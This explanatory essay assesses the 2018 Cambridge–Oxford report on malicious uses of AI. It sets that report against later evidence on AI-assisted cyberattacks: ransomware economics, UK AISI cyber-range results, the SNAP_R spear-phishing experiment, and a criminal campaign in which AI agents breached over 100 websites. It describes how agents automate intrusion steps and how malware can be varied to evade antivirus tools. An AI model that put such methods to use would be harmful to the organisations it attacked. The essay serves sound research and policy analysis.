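# The Cambridge warning that AI makes sophisticated cyberattacks cheaper and more widely available

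## How cyberattacks work and what AI could change

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into a computer system, damage it or take data from it without permission. Most attacks still take a lot of human work. Somebody has to find a way in, know what to do once inside, and turn the result into money or some other advantage. Researchers and governments now warn that AI will do more of this work, making sophisticated attacks cheaper, faster and available to many more criminals, terrorists and hostile states. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge co-wrote a 2018 report that gave an early such warning.

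The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price started CSER in 2012. Its aim, according to CSER's *About us*, is to reduce the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Cyberattacks are relevant to that aim because most critical infrastructure depends on computer networks. Many scenarios of AI escaping human control also involve hacking, as Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They belong to the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a separate group, and think those scenarios read like science fiction. Ordinary cybercrime falls far short of catastrophe. In a July 2026 study of the US power grid in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, Matthew van der Merwe counted an attack as catastrophic if it blacked out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about ten thousand times more disruption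 than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

### An ordinary ransomware attack

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that criminals can demand payment for the key. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* is a good guide to the trade. The UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published it as a white paper in September 2023. Suppose the victim is a logistics company with a few hundred employees.

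The criminals probably found this company by chance. They scan the internet for devices with a known vulnerability, meaning a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use, and the company turns up because its staff have not installed an update. Scanning is easy to set up, and few victims pay, so spending weeks studying one firm would rarely be worthwhile. Most of the work is sorting the results, which takes patience and some commercial sense more than technical brilliance. Middlemen called initial access brokers make a living from it. A broker collects ways into networks in bulk, tests that they work, estimates how many machines each network holds, looks the company up in business registers and sells the access for thousands of dollars.

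To get in through a vulnerability, attackers need an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the flaw to gain access or cause damage. They seldom write their own. The NCSC and NCA found that an exploit is usually available on criminal forums less than a week after a software maker releases an important patch. A "zero-day", a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, is far more expensive, and most ransomware groups do without one. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, that discovering a zero-day can take months of expert research.

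A stolen password often works just as well, and criminal marketplaces sell passwords for most services for under $100. Some attackers phone an employee and persuade them to let them in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. Exploits were the way in for 32% of intrusions and phone calls for 11%, while email phishing had fallen to 6%. Ransomware cases most often began with an earlier compromise of the same network (30%).

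Controlling one laptop gains the attackers little, though. To hold the company to ransom, they have to work their way across the network until they control its servers and, ideally, its backups. They mostly do this with legitimate programs that system administrators and professional security testers also use, so defenders cannot simply ban them. This is probably the stage where skill matters most, because the programs still need an operator who understands the network, and many criminals are not experts at this. The time it takes varies enormously. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a 2025 case in which about 70 minutes passed between the first infection and the ransomware group's first hands-on activity. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, which cover much more than ransomware, the median intruder went undetected for 14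 days, while the median for espionage was 122 days.

The software is the cheap part of a ransomware attack. It is not technically hard to write, one seller offered the source code of an established family for as little as $2,000, and code from the LockBit and Conti groups has leaked for anyone to use. Most attackers rent it through "ransomware as a service", in which a group supplies the software, a website for customising it and often a channel for negotiating with victims, while its customers, called affiliates, carry out the attack. Affiliates often copy a company's files before locking them so that they can also threaten to publish them. That threat may be enough against a hospital or a law firm, and some groups don't lock files at all. Even ordinary tools can do serious damage. After criminals attacked Ireland's health service in 2021, surgeons in some cases went looking for patients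 who had already had their operations.

Someone then has to do the administrative work of negotiating, setting deadlines, running the site where the group publishes stolen files, and passing the cryptocurrency through a string of exchanges until it is hard to trace. The service's operators used to take about 45% of a ransom and leave the affiliate the rest, because the affiliate did more of the work and needed more skill, but by 2023 competition had reduced the operators' share. The money is not shared widely. A wallet that the NCA linked to the head of the Conti group held about $95 million when that person left, and the remaining members could no longer pay wages. Hughes and colleagues see this sort of dull administration as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses, and an AI system that wrote flawless exploits would not reduce it.

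Little of this is sophisticated. NCSC and NCA blame most ransomware incidents on poor upkeep, such as missing updates and weak passwords, and think that fixing it would interrupt most attacks. The warnings about AI concern sophisticated attacks, where attackers spend their effort differently. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts what it would take for a colleague of median skill, without AI, to repeat thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including those using the Stuxnet and NotPetya malware. Preparing the malicious software took at least a tenth of the total effort in nine of the thirteen, and scouting the target did so in seven. An ordinary ransomware affiliate can buy most of that ready-made. So AI that is good at research and programming appears to offer less to the many criminals who rent their tools than to the few who build their own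 or the people who would like to.

### Where AI comes in

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* picks out one use of such models, finding vulnerabilities in software efficiently, which helps the programmers who want to fix the flaws as well as the criminals who want to use them. With a chatbot, a person reads each answer and decides what to do next. An AI agent is a model that takes actions with software tools, sees the results and continues towards a goal, so it can in principle link several stages of an attack together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, is concerned that agents could keep up large-scale criminal activity without human oversight, as it explains in UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*

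How a developer releases a model also matters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. But anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run them outside the developer's control.

By early 2025 attackers were already trying AI at every stage of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real instances of attempted use, and their examples are mostly modest, such as reading up on published vulnerabilities, adding an encryption function to existing malware, making a fraudulent business email more persuasive, and picking out the sensitive documents in a large store of data. In each of these, AI helps a person with one task but does not carry out the attack itself.

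That difference affects what an experiment can show. Researchers often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences, to test what a model can do alone. This doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, such as a search engine, ready-made tools or a knowledgeable friend. A model might do badly alone and still give a lot of uplift.

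Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed roughly this in *Beyond Automation*. They recruited 40 people to do penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They paired the testers by experience, gave one person in each pair an AI coding agent, and gave everyone eight hours to attack an identical test network. The people with AI made more valid findings and covered more of the network, and more of them found weaknesses on its internal machines. Yet the highest individual score went to someone without AI, and the same agent gained no foothold on any internal machine when the researchers ran it alone. They tested only one AI set-up, chosen partly because it rarely refused permitted security work, so the result doesn't show the limit of what the strongest models can do alone. The testers with AI also strayed outside the permitted targets much more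 often, which is a problem in professional work but would not matter to a criminal.

### Four separate claims

Warnings about AI and cyberattacks tend to combine four claims: that attacks cost less, need less skill, run faster, and can be attempted by more people. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid assessment by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, says in one sentence that AI lets attackers work in fewer steps and less time, which lowers both the cost and the expertise they need. These claims may all be true, but each needs its own evidence because any of them can hold without the others.

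An expert might spend ten days writing a custom tool to get past one company's defences. If AI cuts that to four days, the attack becomes cheaper and can start sooner. A novice who asks the same AI for the same tool might get a program that fails on the company's network, and not be able to tell why. In that case, AI hasn't increased the number of people who can carry out the attack. Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied discussions in the cybercrime underground. AI coding tools mostly helped people who already had skills, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts.

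Even before generative AI was any good at programming, ransomware as a service had sharply reduced the skill that attackers needed. Attackers paid for this with a large share of every ransom.

Attacks can also become faster without changing in other ways. The median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and handing the access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher attributes this to closer cooperation, because the group that breaks in now often installs its partner's preferred software during the initial infection. Better organisation made experienced criminals faster but did not help beginners. Kutscher also does not think that AI was the direct cause of breaches in 2025.

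Skill, connections and access to AI all affect how many people can attempt an attack. NCSC and NCA describe small, low-skilled groups that own ransomware code but often lack the connections to work in the more profitable parts of the business. A model that could turn a beginner into a competent attacker would change little while its developer let only vetted customers use it. The National Academies expect such limits to delay wider access at best, because capable models spread by several routes, including open-weight releases.

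Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which enables more actors to launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks. The summary of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, which could happen even if there were no new attackers.

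The nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimate AI's effect separately on the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm that results. Separate estimates are useful because the same increase in attempts can produce different numbers of successful attacks. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year and 2% succeed, which gives 5,000 attempts and 100 successful attacks. If AI lets those groups make twice as many attempts at the same success rate, there are 200 successful attacks. If AI instead adds 100 novice groups that try just as often but succeed only 0.2% of the time, attempts still double to 10,000, but successful attacks rise only to 110.

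## What the Cambridge report said and when

The Cambridge warning is usually dated June 2026, but no CSER report from that month has turned up, though one may exist. The wording closely matches *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), which CSER helped to write. CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, presented the 2018 report as an alarm about misuse by "rogue states, criminals and terrorists" in a notice titled *CSER releases ground-breaking report on dangers of AI*. The news site Verdict named the same three groups.

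In the 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues considered digital security, physical security (drones, robots and self-driving cars) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and faked video). They come closest to the popular warning in a passage about research priorities, where they expect AI to allow highly sophisticated cyberattacks on a much larger scale. Those attacks could reach victims whom equally skilled attackers would previously have ignored.

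The 2018 report's chapter on digital security names cybercriminals and state actors as the likely attackers and doesn't mention terrorists, who appear mainly in connection with drones and vehicles carrying explosives. The report notes that the three kinds of security overlap, but citing it as a warning about terrorist hackers conflates two chapters. Its overall assessment mentions "criminals, terrorists and authoritarian regimes" together, but only to say that they will adopt AI as they adopted electricity and computer networks, because at some stage it becomes easier to use a general-purpose technology than to avoid it.

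### Who wrote it, and how

The 2018 report is at least as much Oxford's work as Cambridge's. The 26 authors appear in order of contribution. The first, Miles Brundage, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the second, Shahar Avin, at Cambridge's CSER. Eight authors listed an Oxford affiliation and four listed CSER. Most of the others came from universities, think tanks and companies. Three were at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two worked for the security company Endgame, and some of the report's evidence on hacking comes from their research.

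The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired. FHI and CSER organised it with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and participants split into groups to discuss possible attacks and then defences. A smaller group met the next day, agreed that somebody should write a research agenda, and voted on which defences looked useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others then drafted the text and sent it to all the attendees and some other experts.

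The 36 listed participants include Jaan Tallinn, the CSER co-founder, and Ross Anderson of Cambridge. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a particular prediction came from someone who studies criminals or trains neural networks. Brundage and colleagues also warn that not every participant endorses every finding.

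The 2018 report is therefore informed judgement. It does not measure what an attack costs or test whether AI helps a person carry one out.

The report covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. Its forecast therefore ran to early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its examples are mostly systems that do one thing, such as recognising faces, imitating a voice or writing tweets. It predicted that attackers would make particular use of reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. It hardly mentions the general-purpose chatbots and coding agents that attackers use today. The examples have dated more than the argument, which depends on AI's effect on the cost of labour rather than on any particular technique.

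### From cheaper labour to more attacks

Brundage and colleagues start from several properties that AI systems tend to have. They call a system efficient if, after training, it can complete a task more quickly or cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies would let it complete the task many more times. Face recognition is both, since an organisation that has trained such a system can run it on many cameras for much less than it would pay people to watch the screens. AI also spreads easily because researchers often publish code with their papers and others reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks, though the hardware may be expensive.

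If an efficient AI system spreads, more people can afford to carry out a given attack. If the system is also scalable, those who could already afford the attack can carry it out much more often. And once each attempt costs little, it makes sense to attack people and organisations that weren't worth the effort before.

The report gives no figures for this last step, but a made-up example may help. Researching and approaching one small firm takes a fraudster $300 worth of labour, and one attempt in fifty brings in $10,000. An attempt brings in $200 on average, less than it costs, so the fraudster leaves small firms alone. If software does the research and an attempt costs only $30, every firm of this kind becomes a sensible target, even though its security has not changed.

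This argument holds only if labour is the main constraint on attackers. If a fraudster's main difficulty is laundering the money afterwards, cheap research will produce fewer extra crimes than the arithmetic suggests. Brundage and colleagues mention labour costs and the difficulty of recruiting and keeping skilled people as reasons for attackers to try AI, but they don't show that these are the main constraint. Their only figure on the shortage of skilled labour concerns defenders. In a 2016 survey of organisations in eight countries, 82% of decision-makers reported a shortage of cybersecurity skills.

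The 2018 report clearly warns that attacks could become available to many more people, and it says that their costs "may be lowered". Popular versions of the warning add that attacks will become faster, but the report is less clear about this. Its definition of efficiency includes speed, but it predicts only that there will be more attacks in a given period. It doesn't predict that an intruder will get from one infected laptop to the whole network in less time.

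The main concern of the report's digital chapter is that an attacker with a given amount of skill and resources could launch more and larger attacks. In terms Google DeepMind later used, this is more throughput uplift than capability uplift. The report says less about beginners, although its summary includes expertise among the things AI could replace. Its clearest statement about unskilled people gaining skilled abilities is in the list of physical threats, where the example is a self-aiming, long-range sniper rifle.

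Apart from lowering costs, AI can let attackers stay anonymous and keep a psychological distance from their victims, which may make some people willing to attack who would otherwise have held back. As evidence, the report notes that even military drone operators, who still watch their targets and pull the trigger, often develop post-traumatic stress. This argument seems weak for hacking, because ransomware criminals already work from far away and never have to meet the patients whose operations a hospital has cancelled.

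### New attacks and a different typical attack

Besides familiar attacks becoming more common, Brundage and colleagues predicted attacks that people could not carry out without AI. Few people can mimic a stranger's voice convincingly, but speech-synthesis systems were already learning to, and the authors saw no obvious reason why their output could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. AI could also let malware make more of its own decisions when its makers cannot communicate with it. Stuxnet, which disrupted the Iranian nuclear programme, could not receive commands once it had infected computers with no connection to the outside world.

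Other new attacks would use the weaknesses of AI systems themselves. An attacker might slip misleading examples into the data a system learns from, which is called data poisoning, or make an adversarial example, an input designed to fool a trained system. For instance, changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign could make a self-driving car misread a sign that any person would recognise. If one central system controls many robots, a single trick could make them all fail together. Using AI for defence can therefore give attackers something extra to attack, and the authors thought too few people were working on this.

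The report's third prediction is that typical attacks will become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit the weaknesses of AI. The first two changes follow from the same reasoning about cheap labour. The prediction about tracing is less well supported for hacking, because it comes from the point about anonymity. The report's example there is an assassin who sends an autonomous weapon instead of going in person.

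All of these predictions depend on nobody developing adequate defences. AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that people can use it for good or harmful ends, so the authors doubt that researchers could avoid the problem simply by declining to build harmful things.

### The phishing example

Brundage and colleagues' most developed example is phishing, in which an attacker poses as somebody trustworthy to get information or money from a victim. Ordinary phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing uses facts about one person, such as their employer, interests or colleagues' names, to make the message more convincing. The most advanced spear phishing takes skilled work, because the attacker has to pick out a valuable target, research that person's social and professional contacts, and write a message that could plausibly come from one of them.

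Attackers have therefore had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring each message. Graham Cluley's *How to spear-phish Twitter users with greater success* quotes the security researchers John Seymour and Philip Tully, who cite earlier studies that put the success rate at roughly 5% to 14% for large-scale phishing and 45% for large-scale manual spear phishing. At 5%, 1,000 generic messages would catch 50 people. At 45%, an attacker would have to research and write about 110 messages to catch as many. Copying a message 1,000 times is less work, so bulk phishing is worthwhile even though most people ignore it.

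If AI did the research and writing, attackers could send tailored messages in bulk and be less selective about who received them. Brundage and colleagues add that an attacker might not need to speak the victim's language. They think similar reasoning applies to most kinds of cyberattack that currently take a non-trivial amount of human labour.

The report's main proof of concept is SNAP_R, a system that Seymour and Tully of the security company ZeroFox presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2016. They explain in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* that Twitter suited them because it had a lot of personal data, tolerated automated posting, and was full of shortened links and informal language. SNAP_R used a recurrent neural network, an older type of text-generating model, trained on spear-phishing data from authorised security tests. It wrote tweets aimed at particular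 users and posted them when those users were most likely to see and answer them.

In a pilot, Seymour and Tully used SNAP_R to send 90 posts to people who had used the hashtag #cat. The click-through rate was 17% after two hours and between 30% and 66% after two days. The range is wide because they could trace 27 clicks (30%) to Twitter's own link service but could not tell how many of the others came from people rather than bots.

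They then tested SNAP_R against a person for two hours. The person reached about 200 targets and got 49 clicks, while SNAP_R reached 819 and got 275. SNAP_R got more than five times as many clicks mostly because it sent about four times as many messages. Its click rate was also higher, at roughly 34% compared with the person's 25%.

The comparison is of limited help because, according to Seymour and Tully's own notes, the person was copying and pasting messages to different hashtags. They therefore tested machine-tailored messages against bulk messages sent by hand, not against the careful human work that AI was supposed to make cheap. The best available comparison for that is the 45% from earlier studies, which falls in the middle of SNAP_R's range, so the system may have done better than a careful human or a good deal worse. A click also doesn't guarantee a break-in, since the victim may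 still refuse to type in a password or have a browser without the flaw the attacker needs. The experiment does show that by 2016 software could send personalised messages several times faster than a person could paste generic ones, without an obvious loss of clicks. This supports the claim about scale, though Brundage and colleagues report the result only as "a high rate of clicks", without the numbers.

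### The rest of the evidence

Brundage and colleagues wrote that the publicly disclosed offensive uses of AI were all experiments by "white hat" researchers, who look for weaknesses to get them fixed. They knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but noted that investigators might struggle to distinguish AI from human labour or simple automation. They thought real attacks would come soon, if they hadn't already. The thousands of attempts that Google DeepMind's researchers later studied support that prediction.

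The report also cites a survey in which 62% of respondents at a Black Hat conference expected attackers to use AI within twelve months. The survey shows little beyond what people in the industry were worried about in 2017.

The experiments are more informative. Several concern malware that evades detection, and the two Endgame authors, Hyrum Anderson and Bobby Filar, worked on some of them. One generated web addresses for malware to contact after infecting a machine. Defenders try to block such addresses, but neither people nor software could tell these from legitimate ones. In another, Anderson and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to alter malware so that it might get past antivirus software.

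A criminal could set up something similar with public services such as Google's VirusTotal, which lets anyone upload a file and check whether more than 60 security tools flag it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that attackers could use AI to produce many variants of a program, submit them and keep the ones the tools missed. They give no success rates for any of these experiments. In each case AI does one job within an attack, and someone still has to get the program onto a victim's network and profit from the access.

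The closest thing to a complete automated attack was the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams built programs that, without human help, attacked one another's systems while defending their own. The winning program then did poorly against human security experts. The authors agreed with the organisers that such systems would improve rapidly, but the 2016 results suggested that people were still well ahead.

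The report gives one real case to show that attackers wanted scale. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages carrying malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. The report assumes that this took significant time and effort and could have gone further with automation, but it allows that the hackers may have automated some of it already. The case would support the report's argument better if they had. If they did it all by hand, it shows that a well-funded state could already pay people to do mass spear phishing, and that cheaper labour would matter more to other attackers.

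Taken together, this is good evidence that researchers could automate some parts of an attack in 2018. It gives little support to the consequences the report predicted, which rest mostly on reasoning.

### The invented scenarios

Brundage and colleagues also wrote several short fictional scenarios, which are memorable and easy to mistake for findings. They say the scenarios are not definitive forecasts and that some might not be technically possible within five years.

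One scenario in the report is about Jackie, who manages a security robot from the same computer on which she browses Facebook. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains. She sees an advertisement for a train set and opens the brochure, which contains malware that steals her password for the robot. AI chooses the bait, a freelancer writes the malicious code, and the thieves put the password up for sale. This division of labour is quite realistic and looks a lot like the existing criminal market, except that software does one of the jobs.

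The other hacking story is much larger in scale. Developers add neural networks to fuzzing, a method of finding vulnerabilities by feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs. The networks pick out promising places to look. At first the improved method makes large companies and parts of Western governments safer. A year or two later, organised criminals in eastern Europe adopt it and build ransomware called WannaLaugh, which they keep supplying with new exploits. It infects hundreds of millions of devices, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. The epidemic ends only when software makers release countermeasures that break into infected machines to clean them, permanently disabling millions more devices.

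Devices with up-to-date software mostly resist WannaLaugh. Its victims are people with older phones and laptops and cheap internet-connected gadgets. So even in the report's most dramatic story about hacking, AI finds many more ways into poorly secured devices rather than defeating good security, which is closer to how most ransomware works today.

Alongside the stories, the report lists possible uses of AI. Some are technically ambitious, such as hacking tools that respond creatively when the target changes its behaviour and might eventually outperform people, "though perhaps not for some time". Criminals might also use AI for more mundane tasks, such as estimating how much a victim would be willing to pay, processing payments, or talking with ransomware victims. These mundane uses deserve more attention than they tend to get. If dull administration limits many criminal businesses, as the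 Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's researchers believe, a chatbot that negotiates ransoms could matter more than one that writes exploits.

### What the authors recommended

Brundage and colleagues make four main recommendations, which seem uncontroversial. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take possible misuse of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. The field should borrow good practice from areas with longer experience of such problems, such as computer security. And more kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

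The first two recommendations responded to a worry raised at the workshop. Policymakers who don't understand the technology may write bad rules. Researchers who fear bad rules, or damage to the field's reputation and funding, may then avoid the subject, which leaves policymakers knowing even less.

The longer list of questions for further research includes proposals for much wider use of red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find weaknesses, and for forecasting which AI advances would help attackers, so that defenders could prepare. It also includes the question of whether governments or others might monitor inputs to AI, such as hardware, data and skilled people.

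The most contentious questions were about openness. Machine learning researchers normally published everything, often including the code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results for security reasons. But they also stressed the benefits of open research, wondered whether formal risk assessments before publication might be premature, and worried that companies would use security as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

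*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also suggested "central access", where customers use an AI system through its provider without getting the technical details. Companies that keep their models on their own servers now work roughly this way. The report included the question of how this could last as computing power and expertise spread to more people, which open-weight models have since made a practical question.

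### Their own doubts

The authors did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would gain the advantage. They thought no one could make a confident long-term prediction, and allowed that technologies unrelated to AI might matter more. They were also wary of reading too much into recent progress. Researchers often choose tasks that look tractable, so rapid improvement on popular tasks is weaker evidence about other tasks than it first seems.

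Brundage and colleagues were more hopeful about hacking in particular than the press coverage suggests. The properties that make attacks cheap also make defences cheap, and spam filters were already an example. They expected defenders to prevail wherever a solution was visible, needed little new coordination and suited the people who would have to pay for it. They thought it would probably be much harder to protect people from manipulation than to protect computers from hacking. Phishing is a difficult case because it attacks a computer system by manipulating a person.

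The report was less optimistic about who would get the protection. Governments and large companies have the most to lose, so they would probably adopt new defences first, and the report concluded that the largest harms were also the least likely. Small businesses, poorer states and individuals would have to rely on the protection built into the products they used. People harmed by weak security often can't fix it themselves. For example, someone whose personal details leak from a company's database had no say in how the company protected them.

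They also did not expect restrictions on access to keep AI from everyone, because some people would not comply and determined attackers with enough money could steal the code. They were more hopeful that a combination of safer systems, more careful disclosure and better-informed policymakers could reduce the risk from less capable attackers. If they were right, such measures would mostly stop the newcomers that the popular warning is about, while capable states would get the technology anyway.

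The 26 authors also disagreed among themselves, and expected many of the disagreements to last until there was more data on real attacks and defences. They didn't think this was a reason to wait before taking precautions.

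## Whether AI makes attacks cheaper

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues reasoned that cheaper labour would lead to more attacks, but they had no figures for what an attack cost. Some figures now exist from a UK government test and from a criminal campaign that a security researcher watched in progress. These figures are easy to misread because most attacks fail, so a successful attack can be expensive even when each attempt is very cheap.

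### Cost per attempt and cost per success

Suppose each attempt at an attack costs the attacker c and succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/p of them on average to succeed once, so the expected cost per success is c/p. The attack is profitable on average when the gain from a success exceeds c/p.

A more reliable model can turn an attack from a loss into a profit even if the price of an attempt stays the same. One run in the UK government's test cost roughly £65. If an attempt at that price had a 2% chance of success, an attacker would need 50 attempts on average and spend £3,250 per success. With a 20% chance, the attacker would need five attempts on average and spend £325. A criminal who could get £1,000 out of a small business would therefore lose money in the first case and make money in the second. Both success rates are hypothetical and do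 not come from the test.

Someone using an AI agent also has to decide when to give up on a target. Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, so a longer attempt costs more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports joint work with the security company Irregular, calculates cost per success as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost falls at first as the token limit rises, because very short attempts hardly ever succeed. It then rises because the extra tokens are mostly used on attempts that have already gone wrong.

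Across AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full allowance, the longer attempts would cost 25 times as much and succeed six times as often, so each success would cost about four times as much. A criminal with thousands of possible victims would therefore do better to give up early and try another, while spies who want to get into one particular ministry may have to pay for the long attempts.

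### Costs besides computing

Tokens are only part of an attacker's spending. Before the attack, the attacker may also have to rent servers, buy stolen passwords and set up the software. After a success, somebody has to negotiate with the victim, launder the money and usually give partners a share. The attack is profitable when p(G − s) is greater than c + F/n, where F is the one-off costs spread over n attempts, G is the gain and s is the costs that follow a success. The calculation should also include the risk of arrest, since even a failed attempt can leave evidence, but nobody has a good estimate of that risk in money.

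These other costs limit how much attackers can save by using AI. For example, an attack might cost £1,000, including £400 for technical work that an AI agent could do for £65. Using the agent would make the technical work 84% cheaper but the whole attack only about a third cheaper. Even if the agent were free, the attack would still cost £600.

People may also still do part of the technical work. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who used an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. The agent found targets and their vulnerabilities, looked for exploit tools and launched attacks without human help. But the confirmed impact came from vulnerabilities that the attacker exploited manually, so a cost estimate that counted only the agent's tokens would leave out that labour.

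### A test on a simulated corporate network

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" divides an attack on a corporate network into 32 steps, from scouting to full takeover. The testers give an agent access to the network and a token budget, then count the steps it completes. The NCSC published results in March 2026 in a post by Paul J and Alan Steer. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* notes that AISI and the NCSC worked on the post together.

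*Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an unofficial summary of that post, gives the main results for seven models released before March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, completed an average of 15.6 steps with extended time, at about £65 per attempt. The best model of 18 months earlier had completed fewer than two, and the summary calls this a sixfold improvement.

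Most of this holds up. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) cites AISI's paper on its methods for a cost of about $80 for the best Opus run, which is close to the £65.

The sixfold improvement fits a rise from fewer than two steps to the 9.8 that Opus 4.6 averaged without extended time. A rise to 15.6 steps would be an increase of more than 7.8 times, and it would compare a short run with a long one, since AISI gave its oldest models no more than 10 million tokens. The sixfold figure also measures steps completed, not cost.

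Each step gained from the extra time cost much more than the earlier ones. If the first 9.8 steps took 10 million tokens and cost rose in proportion to tokens, those steps cost about £6.50 and the next six cost nearly £60. But the agent needed no extra help from a skilled person to complete them, and £60 is very little compared with an expert's wages.

Opus 4.6 never finished all 32 steps, so £65 was the cost of a failed attempt, and the test gives no cost per success for that model. Completing half the steps on average doesn't mean a 50% chance of taking over the network. As an illustration, if the steps were equally hard and an agent got only one try at each, a 95% success rate per step would mean completing all 32 about 19% of the time, and a 98% rate would mean completing them about 52% of the time. At £65 an attempt, that three-point improvement would cut the cost per success from about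 £335 to £124, though it might be hard to notice on any single step.

Real steps vary in difficulty. Opus 4.6's best run completed 22 of them, but according to Bowley these made up only about six of the 14 hours the paper estimated a human expert would need. Its worst run stopped at 11, so someone paying for a single attempt couldn't be sure how far it would get.

AISI's network was also easier to attack than many real ones. The agent didn't have to find its own way in. There were no active defenders and little of the security software that companies often use, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. On a well-defended network, p would probably be lower, and a failed attempt could alert the victim and spoil the next one. But many criminals wouldn't need to meet the requirement to finish every step. A thief who copies valuable files after step 20 can demand money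 for them without controlling the rest of the network.

### A campaign at about $50 per break-in

Evidence from real targets became available in October 2026. Cairn is an open-source program that coordinates AI agents working towards a goal, and some criminals who used it for hacking had left their control panels open to anyone on the internet. In *Inside Cairn*, an investigation for the security company NorForge, Snorre Fagerland (2026) identified more than 20 panels that were probably malicious. The busiest group used Chinese and had over 1,100 attack projects across 14 panels, mostly aimed at organisations in the US, Japan and Australia.

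Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes this campaign to one hacker, who gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions on tactics. From 25 September to mid-October the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at more than 100. Fagerland estimated that they used about $5,000 worth of tokens.

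Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge put the average cost of real attacks at about $5 per project, including failures, and the success rate at about 10%. Dividing the cost by the success rate (c/p) gives about $50 per success. The $5 is a rough estimate because NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents used, and the groups it studied had different standards for calling a project complete. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, $500 for a break-in would be cheap. A person who needed only two hours per site would take more than a year of full-time work to attack 1,200 sites.

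The value of the break-ins is much less clear. The group seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems so it could make money from them later, and Reuters could not establish how much data the group took, if any. The home appliance company SharkNinja told Reuters that its affected site carried only product support information. Brokers can sell access to a company's network for thousands of dollars, but access to a site like that might be worth almost nothing. The campaign shows that AI made breaking into websites cheap, but not whether the hacker made a profit.

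It also doesn't contradict AISI's result, even though $5 bought the hacker a one-in-ten chance of success and £65 bought AISI only failures. The hacker's agents could fail at nine sites and still succeed at the tenth, while AISI's agents had to take over one whole network.

### Why small targets could become worthwhile

As Brundage and colleagues argued, cheaper attempts make it worth attacking victims who have less to lose. In the £65 example, the new targets would be those worth between £325 and £3,250 to a criminal. There are probably many of them, because most businesses are small.

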